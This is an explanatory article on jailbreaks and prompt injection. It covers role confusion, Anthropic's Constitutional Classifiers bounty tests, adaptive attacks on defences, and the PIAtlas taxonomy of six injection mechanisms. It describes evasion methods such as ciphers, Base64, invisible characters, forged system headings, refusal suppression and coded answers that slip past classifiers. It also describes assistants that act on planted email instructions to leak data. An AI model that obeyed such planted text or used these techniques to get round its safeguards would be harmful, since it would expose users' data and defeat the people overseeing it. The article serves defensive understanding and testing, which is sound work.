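# Jailbreak and prompt-injection attack classes, and why they are tested separately from application design

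## How a model reads text, and what the attack names mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies build chatbots, email assistants and coding agents on such models, and people attack these products mostly by writing text. The model may misread that text, disregard its training because of it, or treat it as an instruction when the application supplied it only as material to work on.

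Most of these attacks are called jailbreaks or prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is input meant to make a model produce what its safety training tells it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text from an attacker that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Attackers also disguise text with unusual languages or invisible characters, and tamper with the step that turns text into numbers. They use an assistant's own tools for *exfiltration*, which means moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it.

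Testing an AI product against these attacks requires a *testing scope*, a statement of which components, attackers and harms the test covers. One option is to test how the model handles hostile text separately from the design of the software around it. Whether that separation makes sense depends on where in the system each attack takes effect, which is easier to see by following one ordinary request from start to finish.

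### One email, from characters to tool call

Ana has an email assistant that can search her mailbox, save drafts and send messages. She asks it to translate her newest email into English. The email is in Spanish and is about lunch.

Her request starts out as characters, each with a number in the Unicode standard. Unicode covers nearly every script in use and also includes invisible characters. An evasion attack can use this range by including characters that the model receives but a person can't see, or by making the request in a language that the safety training hardly covered.

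The *tokenizer* then converts the text into tokens, and converts the model's output tokens back into text. A *token* is a numbered piece of text. A common English word is often one token, while a rare word can take several. The model receives only the numbers, so someone who can edit the tokenizer's vocabulary file can change which text a number stands for without changing the model.

The application then joins everything into one sequence. The *system prompt* comes first and holds the standing instructions that the application's developer gives the model before the user writes. Here it would tell the model, roughly, to help Ana with her mail and which tools it may call. Ana's request follows. A message template puts reserved marker tokens around each part to label its role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists the usual roles: system, user, the assistant's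 replies, its private reasoning, and tool output. The labelled parts are still a single stream. If the tokenizer can turn typed text into one of the reserved markers, an attacker can forge a label. Most prompt injection uses ordinary words and doesn't need forged labels.

The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Safety training shifts those probabilities so that a request for a nerve agent recipe, for example, leads to a refusal. Jailbreaks are attempts to prevent that refusal. Many products also run a *guard classifier*, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks suspect ones. In those products, the attacker needs text that gets past both the safety training and the classifier.

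Ana's email isn't in the sequence yet, because the assistant has to fetch it. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format, and the surrounding software recognises it and searches the mailbox. The software then runs the email through the same tokenizer and template as Ana's request and adds it to the sequence under a tool label. Next, the model writes the translation and perhaps another tool call to save it as a draft. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes agents as this kind of loop, in which software acts on the model's output and feeds the result back as input. If a stranger has planted instructions in the email, they enter the sequence when the software fetches it. Stolen data leaves when a tool call or a link in the displayed reply carries it out of the mailbox.

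### The context in three parts

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, write everything the model receives as a *context*

$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user message, and $d$ the data: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, messages from other agents, stored memory. Developers mean the model to follow $s$ and $u$ and to treat $d$ purely as content.

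An injection is then a change to the context, $\mathcal{T}(C, x)$, that inserts the attacker's text $x$, a run of $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$. If $x$ goes into $u$, the injection is *direct*: it comes in the attacker's own message to the model. If it goes into one of the segments of $d$, the injection is *indirect*, planted in content the model reads for someone else. The model generates a response $R$, with some randomness, and a yes-or-no judge decides whether $R$ achieves the attacker's objective $O$ against the policy in $s$ or the intent of $u$. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the judge answers yes when the attacker inserts $x$. What the attacker is looking for is

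$$p^{*} = \max_{x \in V^k} p(x)$$

that is, the highest chance of success that any string of that length can reach.

The formula shows how little a fixed test measures. A tester who runs a list of known attacks gets an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal. Even the best string on the list gives only a lower bound on the quantity above. Testers can't close the gap by trying every string. With a vocabulary of $10^5$ tokens and strings of 50 tokens, Damianakis and Psounis count about $10^{250}$ possibilities, so they sort injections by six mechanisms of construction instead of by wording.

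Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives an example of each placement in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject (Willison, 2025). In the harmless example, which is direct injection, a user gets a translation app to talk like a pirate. The worrying example involves an assistant like Ana's. A stranger sends her an email containing a request to send the latest sales figures to an outside address. The assistant only had to read the email, but it acts on the request, which Ana didn't write and may never see.

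The position of a piece of text doesn't always show who wrote it, though. Suppose Ana copies the stranger's email and pastes it into her own message. The planted sentence is now in $u$, so the attack would be direct if we classified it by position. But the stranger still wrote the sentence, and the model reads it on Ana's behalf. Authorship is the better guide for a tester who wants to know what a stranger can do to her.

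An injection can also happen without an attacker. Willison describes a developer who loaded the documentation for one of Willison's software projects into a question-answering demo and asked it for the meaning of life. The search step retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt about pretending to be a witty gerbil, and the chatbot answered as a gerbil. Willison called it an accidental indirect injection. The formula above assumes an attacker with an objective, so it doesn't cover this case, but the mechanism is the same.

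### The order of authority

Model developers try to deal with this by ranking the channels. Damianakis and Psounis put together the following order from several vendors' documents.

| Authority | Channels |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model developer's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | System prompt of the platform or provider |
| High | Prompt of the developer or operator; most descriptions of available tools |
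| Medium | The end user's message and settings |
| Low or none, depending on vendor | The assistant's earlier replies and its working notes |
| None | Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, messages from other agents, automatically stored memory, uploaded files, text quoted inside a user message |

The rule for applying this ranking comes from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. By default, text from a lower channel must not override an instruction from a higher one, however official the text sounds. Prompt injection breaks this rule somewhere below the top row, while jailbreaks target the top row itself. Ana's pasted email belongs in the bottom row even though it sits inside her message, so under the ranking, at least, it counts as a stranger's text. The table isn't a standard, and vendors disagree about some rows, including the one for the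 assistant's own earlier replies.

The model learns this order in training, but nothing in the input format enforces it. NIST traces many of the security holes in these applications to data and instructions not reaching the model in separate channels. It compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program pastes them into its query. Database programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives both in one sequence, with no separate slot for data.

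Ye and colleagues tested how well role labels work and found that the style of a passage can outweigh its label in a model's internal activity. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in five different role labels, and trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from the model's internal activity which label was present. Since the passages were identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the labels. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With all labels removed, the figure was 83%. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user labels, the reasoning passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

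The gardening conversation is only one example, but the same researchers found the pattern in other models too. They also measured 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the probe detected the least confusion about roles and 70% where it detected the most. For Ana, this means a model can give a sentence in a stranger's email the authority of a user if the sentence sounds enough like something a user would type.

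This works far less often on newer models. Willison (2026), in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, relays a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of 720 indirect injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running in Anthropic's coding agent with its automatic safety checks on. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand, which makes the result stronger. But a count of failed attempts doesn't show whether a model resists because it registers the text as tool output or because the request resembles attacks from its training, a question Ye and colleagues raise about all such scores. In the first case the model should resist new attacks too, while in the second a sufficiently unfamiliar attack may succeed.

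### Where jailbreaks and injections overlap

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's own safety training to get content the model learned to refuse. They define an injection by its method, in which the attacker's text overrides instructions in $s$ or $u$ because the model fails to keep trusted instructions and untrusted input apart. Because the definitions use different criteria, an attack can meet both or just one.

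Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor, making a translation tool write computer code, and extracting a confidential system prompt are only injections. They break the application's rules, but safety training doesn't teach the model to refuse them. In the "grandma" exploit, a user asks the model to play a grandmother who used to recite some dangerous recipe. Sent to a model with no system prompt, this is only a jailbreak, because there are no application instructions to override. NIST describes attacks that are both, in which an attacker injects a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt and gets restricted output.

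So the text alone doesn't determine which label applies. The grandmother story is just a jailbreak when it is sent to a bare model, but it is also an injection when it is sent to a support bot whose system prompt restricts it to billing questions. Safety rules blur the distinction further because, as Willison points out, chat products often keep some of them in the system prompt. Rules kept there are open to injection in a way that trained-in refusals are not.

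Willison cares about the boundary because a filter trained on jailbreaks may block the grandmother prompt but miss the request to forward the sales figures, which is harmless in itself and merely comes from the wrong person. Fogel (2025), in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, attributes this to the traces that jailbreaks leave because they have to work against the model's training, such as role-play set-ups, encodings and claims of special permission. A planted instruction that fits the application's normal job doesn't have to work against that training, so it leaves no such traces. This seems right for well-made injections, but Fogel writes for a security vendor and gives no measurements. The contrast is also less clear than he suggests, since Damianakis and Psounis report that personas, phrases that suppress refusals and strings of apparent nonsense, which all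 began as jailbreak techniques, appear in prompt injections too.

Some attacks on agents fit neither name. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding agent to download an archive and run code that looked innocent. The code then loaded a malicious file from the archive in place of a standard component. Rehberger reported that the attack worked 80% of the time. Willison first discussed it as prompt injection, then agreed with a commenter that it wasn't the classic kind because the model had never followed a planted instruction. He settled on the name "confused environment attack".

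### Who uses which name

The main reference works define jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, holds that prompt injection requires trusted and untrusted text to be joined together, and that jailbreaking is a separate class of attack on the model's own safety filters. NIST classes jailbreaking as one kind of "direct prompting attack". Its earlier edition put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. MITRE, the US non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives jailbreaking its own entry. That entry, *LLM Jailbreak*, defines the attack by the safety behaviour it defeats and includes editing the model's weights, which takes no prompt and so can't be a kind of injection. But it overlaps with *Direct*, MITRE's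 entry for direct injection, which also includes misusing a model to generate harmful content. ATLAS has a third injection entry besides direct and indirect, *Triggered*, for malicious prompts set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment. OWASP, a software security non-profit, put prompt injection first again in its 2026 list of risks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported. OWASP differs most from Willison. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection, but recommends different remedies: system prompts and input handling against injection, and continual updates to the model's training against jailbreaks.

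Specialists confuse the terms too. Sander Schulhoff, who ran the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, writes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that he thought jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection until an online discussion with Willison and others changed his mind. Fogel, in an article about this confusion, says MITRE classifies jailbreaks under prompt injection, which doesn't match MITRE's entry. The phrase "prompt injection coverage" in a test report could have any of these meanings, so a buyer has to ask which one is intended.

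### Runtime-level and application-level threats

Attacks under any of these names can also be divided by where the weakness lies. A *runtime-level threat* is an attack that arrives as input while the model runs and exploits how the model, its tokenizer or its filters read text. An *application-level threat* is a flaw in what the surrounding software lets the model's output read, call, display or change. The theft in Ana's case needs both the runtime-level threat, which is the planted sentence about sales figures, and the application-level threat, which is her assistant's ability to send mail to any address without asking her first.

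Neither term is standard, and "runtime" can mislead. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, a chapter of its online guide the AI Exchange, uses the word for ordinary attacks on an AI system in operation, such as breaking into the database that feeds documents to the model or altering the model's parameters on a live server. The chapter also covers cases where a model's output contains a malicious script and a website runs it. Attacks through the model's input are in a different chapter. Much of what OWASP calls a runtime threat is therefore application-level or plain computer security in the terms above.

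There is also a substantive disagreement about where prompt injection belongs. Willison and Fogel both call it an attack on the application, because the application joined untrusted text to trusted text and the damage depends on what the application can do. Evidence from Ye and colleagues points to the model, which received correct labels but was swayed by style. Both descriptions are accurate, since the developer created the exposure and the model failed to keep the roles apart. Classifying the injected text as runtime-level and the assistant's powers as application-level at least lets a tester examine the two separately.

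OWASP similarly distinguishes between a jailbreak, which overrides an agent's safety constraints while the agent stays inside its permitted boundary, and "agent escape", in which the agent uses tools or systems outside that boundary. The defence against agent escape lies in the infrastructure. In OWASP's made-up example, an attacker wears down a coding agent over eight turns, until it tries to list files it would have refused to touch at the start. The jailbreak succeeds, but the command returns nothing because a sandbox confines the agent to one directory. OWASP acknowledges that an agent with very broad permissions can still do harm after a jailbreak without leaving its authorised scope.

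## Jailbreaks: Anthropic's public test of its Constitutional Classifiers

For one week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by a new set of guard classifiers. The target was a plain chatbot with no mailbox to search, so an attack could succeed only by getting the model to write something it was supposed to refuse. The test therefore comes close to isolating a runtime-level threat.

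### Why refusals fail

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its token probabilities, rather than adding code that checks each request against a list. Claude is less likely to refuse a request in an unfamiliar form, such as a rare language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's account of the test, mentions very long prompts and odd capitalisation as other examples. Claude also picks tokens partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on another try.

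Anthropic tested Claude with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks known at the time. When Claude had only its safety training as protection, 86% of them worked. That rate doesn't apply to malicious requests in general. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, that they had discarded prompts that couldn't get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training.

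### What the classifiers check

The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model trained to help but not to refuse writes sample requests and answers for each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these samples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless queries. They train the classifiers, two separate language models, on the result.

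One of these, the input classifier, reads the prompt. It blocks forbidden requests, and also attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer unreadable to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. The other, the output classifier, reads the answer while the model is writing it. After each token it estimates

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:k})$$

where $t_{1:k}$ are the first $k$ tokens of the answer and $y = 1$ means that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks, but it also interrupts more harmless answers.

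The two classifiers and the model's refusals are all learned, so each of these three layers can miss some attacks. Combining them helps to the extent that they miss different attacks.

### What makes a jailbreak universal

Anthropic was mainly looking for a *universal* jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a prompting method that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They reason that a person without scientific training needs help with many steps to make a weapon, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. They illustrate this with a process of $N$ steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If every step needs a detailed answer and the steps are independent, the attacker completes a ten-step process with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

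This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption of independence, but a method that succeeds on one chemistry question may well succeed on the next. And an expert may need help with only one step. Willison was disappointed with the goal because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap in the protection.

### The paid test and the public challenge

Before the public challenge, Anthropic ran a two-month bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. The programme paid for jailbreaks, which some vendors' bounty rules exclude. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours". Participants knew how the system was built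 and could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions.

A language model scored each answer by comparing it with a list of key facts taken from an unrestricted model's answers to the same question. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unrestricted model's average score. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions. Nine had passing answers to more than six, but when the graders required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report had more than five.

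The test used a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too many refusals for a commercial product. Most of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that scored points through length. Although the test was aimed at the model, one report that first looked like a universal jailbreak exposed a flaw in the application. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through.

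Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

The public challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. It drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days, no one got the model to answer all eight. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their four methods universal. A second was borderline, because the participant had to feed the model parts of the last answer. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

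The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, substituting harmless words for dangerous ones, and prompt injection. Prompt injection was possible even though the test had no application, because the input classifier receives the user's text inside a template that describes the classifier's task, which gives an attacker at least those instructions to override.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the chemistry. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as attacks came in. The grader made mistakes, refusing to grade about 10% of submissions on the fourth question, but Anthropic found that a corrected rerun would have changed only 0.26% of all results.

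### Scoring repeated attempts

A low success rate can still mean near-certain success for a patient attacker. If each independent attempt works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. With $p$ = 4.4%, at least one of 100 succeeds about 99% of the time.

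The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate when every attempt fails. If 100 attempts all fail, a tester can rule out rates above roughly 3% with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 3% would produce that result about 5% of the time. The tester can't rule out 1% or 2%. For a larger number of failed attempts, $n$, the limit is about $3/n$. The 720 failed injections against Anthropic's coding agent, mentioned earlier, are therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

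Real attempts are rarely independent, however. An attacker who repeats a prompt that the model always refuses will never succeed, while one who learns from each refusal gets better. The questions also differ in difficulty. In the paid test, the hardest was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A single percentage averages over these differences, and the limit of $3/n$ applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

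### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the first version. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble them, so the input classifier missed the request. Others had the model answer in coded language, which the output classifier couldn't interpret because it never saw the prompt that set up the code.

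Disguises like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The gap between the two is concerning because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

Anthropic's remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so the researchers added a first classifier that needs less compute to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first classifier is a probe, like the one Ye and colleagues used to study role labels. It reads internal activity the model already produces, so it needs almost no extra compute.

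Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with paid attackers and eight questions. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
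| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness from the first row to the last is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final system were as easy to break as the first, 198,000 independent attempts would still produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12% of the time. The zero for the two-stage system also excludes universal jailbreaks that experts found outside the bounty programme, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort to find them.

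### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Those experts were revising their attacks in response to the defence they faced, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. Attacks revised this way are called *adaptive attacks*. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used them on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

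In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best candidates to write the next batch. One defence in the study repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. A standard fixed set of attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but this adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against another defence, which trains the model on examples of injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adaptive search succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks.

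Four of the 12 defences were separate filters, the type most similar to Anthropic's classifiers. Attacks got past three of them in more than 90% of cases and past the fourth in 71%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected subset of cases, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

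Constitutional Classifiers weren't among the 12 defences tested, so these results don't show that they would fail as badly. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power and access to the filters' confidence scores, to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. Anthropic's bounty tests instead measure how much work a break takes.

Developers can train a model on a fixed set of known attacks, or tune a filter to them, without making it safe against the next one. Passing such a test is necessary, but it is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who keeps revising. The fall in jailbreak success rate that Anthropic reported, from 86% to 4.4%, comes from a prepared set of prompts, even though some used techniques absent from the classifiers' training. The public challenge is better evidence because its participants could react to what they saw.

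### Results for current models

OpenAI still reports a rate: on its own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques. It also runs classifiers and later misuse detection on top of the model's refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the rate at which attackers get through the whole system.

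Anthropic's recent results concern the severity of jailbreaks more than their frequency. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company said that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The model's classifiers send suspicious requests to an older model, which happened in under 5% of sessions. At launch, they were strict enough to send the question "What is protein?" to the older model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

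Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and says the bypass only got responses to requests within that margin. A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming.

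The dispute showed that there was no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity, so Anthropic drafted one with industry partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The rating depends on the date as well as the model's output. Getting a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have rated as severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today.

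In the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the highest level. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are equally robust. Anthropic still thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully immune to jailbreaks.

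## Direct prompt injection: what 444,498 recorded attack instructions show

In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the application's own instructions. People have practised such attacks in games, contests and research projects since at least 2022, and many of the records are public. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets of direct and indirect injections into one corpus and labelled part of it with PIAtlas, their classification of injections by six construction mechanisms.

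The twenty datasets held 868,374 records. Almost half were exact duplicates, and removing them left 444,498 attack instructions, of which about 64% are direct. Games and contests supplied 94% of these instructions. Roughly half, 221,900, come from Gandalf and a variant of it, games in which players try to persuade a chatbot to reveal a password. Another 47,682 come from a 2024 contest at the security conference SaTML, where teams tried to extract a secret from a defended model. The largest source of indirect instructions, with 148,514, is the contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), in which participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it use its tools without the user's permission.

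The total of 444,498 somewhat overstates the variety, because a single extra space makes an instruction count as new and some of what players typed into the games wasn't an attack. The corpus also leaves out the largest known collection, over 40 million raw Gandalf submissions that Lakera, the company that made the game, keeps private.

Only two of the contests have usable records of success. In SaTML, 4.9% of distinct submissions reached their goal, compared with 1.4% in LLMail-Inject, or 2.2% combined. Damianakis and Psounis take this to suggest that working injections are rare even among carefully chosen strings. But the combined rate includes every clumsy first try, so it is a poor guide to how a persistent attacker would do. The four best teams in LLMail-Inject each solved 35 or 36 levels, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*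 (2025), by Microsoft's security response centre. The two rates also don't show that direct injection is easier than indirect, because the contests had different goals and defences.

### Six ways to ask for a pancake recipe

Suppose a translation app has a system prompt that tells the model to translate whatever the user types and do nothing else, but a user wants it to write a pancake recipe. Damianakis and Psounis keep a request like this fixed and ask what else the user could change in the text to make the model comply.

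They describe the model's handling of a text as six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against the instructions it already has, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in the context of a situation, and chooses the form of its reply. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and an attacker can change one part without changing the others. This simplifies the model's behaviour, and they don't claim that the network contains these six steps.

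The simplest attack targets **the instruction itself**. The user asks for the recipe, says that this request replaces the earlier ones, or presents the recipe as the last step of the translation. Developers train models to follow instructions, but models are poor at distinguishing the instructions they should follow from other text. One defence is to train the model on which channels have authority over others. Another is task-drift detection, which uses a classifier to check the model's internal activity for signs that it has left its assigned task.

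The user could also change **the apparent source** by putting the request under a heading that names the system, or by inventing an earlier exchange in which the assistant agreed to give recipes. Models learn during training to trust the layout of a conversation, so they can give text with the right layout the same authority as the developer's instructions. The application can defend against this by marking untrusted text clearly or passing it in a separate field, which makes a forged heading easier to tell from a real one.

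Attacks on **legibility** use text that the model can read but a filter can't. The user might write the request in an unusual language or in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. They might also use invisible characters, or split the request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to join. A filter trained mostly on plain English may miss all of these. Defenders can decode the text before checking it, or flag statistically improbable text.

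Some users give the model **a reason to comply** with their request for the recipe, for example by claiming to be the app's developer or saying that the children are hungry. Models learn from human writing, in which such appeals often work, and later training makes them more likely to help. Developers can train a model to resist persuasion. They can also verify claims of authority outside the prompt, since a login system can establish whether someone is an administrator much more reliably than a language model can.

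The user can change **the situation** by telling the model it is a chef or that the conversation is a game in which recipes win points. Developers train the model to behave well as an assistant, and its good behaviour partly depends on that role. Possible defences are training the model to behave the same way under any framing and limiting the personas it may adopt.

The sixth mechanism is **the form of the response**. The user demands a reply that opens with "Here is your recipe", or forbids the model from refusing. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so once it starts to comply, it tends to continue. Developers can run a classifier on the output, reject replies that don't fit a fixed format, and prevent users from writing the first words of the reply.

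Some of the six mechanisms are easy to confuse. A user who claims in ordinary prose to be the developer is giving a reason to comply, but the same claim in a fake system heading changes the text's apparent source. A forged earlier reply from the assistant also changes the apparent source, while an order about what the assistant must say next changes the form of the response. The labels apply to stretches of text rather than to whole attacks, so one attack can have several. PIAtlas currently lists 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms under the six mechanisms.

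### What the classification leaves out on purpose

PIAtlas ignores how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found the wording. An attacker can change any of these and keep the same construction. Hiding the recipe request in a web page that the app was translating would make the attack indirect, but the words would work on the model in the same way. Damianakis and Psounis likewise treat poisoned tool descriptions, planted memories and messages between agents as new routes for familiar kinds of text.

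This keeps the classification small but separates techniques that look similar. An instruction in an HTML comment is invisible to a person viewing the page but reaches the model as ordinary text, so hiding it this way counts as delivery. Invisible Unicode characters are part of the text the model receives, so using them counts as a change in legibility.

PIAtlas also leaves out much of what made real attacks work, because it covers the runtime-level part of an attack, while a good deal of the ingenuity went into the application-level part. Damianakis and Psounis applied it to thirteen incidents that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. All thirteen attacks manipulated the instruction itself, and none used more than three mechanisms. In August 2025, for example, researchers at the browser company Brave hijacked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, with a plain instruction that they cleverly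 hid behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. Other attacks got data out through images that the chat window loaded automatically.

### How the labels were made

Only 8,663 records have PIAtlas labels, about 2% of the size of the corpus. They are 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 randomly sampled from LLMail-Inject. A template is an attack with the specific request replaced by a placeholder.

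Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the records one at a time and had to quote the words that justified each label. More than 99.5% of the quotations appear verbatim in the records. Damianakis then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers or the source of each record. Their labels matched on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about the six mechanisms, and on the complete set of mechanisms for 87.3% of the records. The complete set of techniques matched for only 56% of the records, so claims about individual techniques are much less reliable.

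This check shows that Claude applied the scheme much as one of its inventors would. There was no second human annotator, so it can't show whether other people would draw the same boundaries, which matters because the scheme has so many fine distinctions.

The labelled set also underrepresents direct injection. It contains nothing from Gandalf or the SaTML contest, which together hold most of the direct attacks in the corpus. Only one of the thirteen benchmarks consists entirely of direct injections, and it contributes five templates. Four others mix direct and indirect injections. The frequencies below therefore describe indirect injection better than direct injection, even if both exploit the same six mechanisms.

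### Benchmarks and contestants choose different attacks

LLMail-Inject is useful for comparison because participants knew which defence each level used and could adapt their attacks. The defences included a classifier run on the text, another run on the model's internal activity, a language model acting as judge, a method of marking untrusted text, and all four combined. Each level paired a defence with a scenario and one of two models, Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. In some scenarios, the assistant had to retrieve the attacker's email from a set of emails before the attack could begin. MSRC counted 370,724 attempts by 224 teams between December 2024 and February 2025.

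The table gives the share of templates that use each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Thirteen benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction itself | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Apparent source | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Legibility | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| Reason to comply | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Situation | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Form of the response | 8.4% | 11.8% |

The first row is close to 100% because every injection contains an instruction, and the labelling rule puts any template that fits nothing else in this class. The biggest difference is in legibility, which the contestants altered more than ten times as often as the benchmarks do. Damianakis and Psounis used the human labels to estimate the effect of the model's labelling errors on these shares. With those errors accounted for, the LLMail-Inject share falls to 63.2% for legibility and 59.3% for the reason to comply. The differences keep their direction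 in every row except the first, where the two shares become practically equal.

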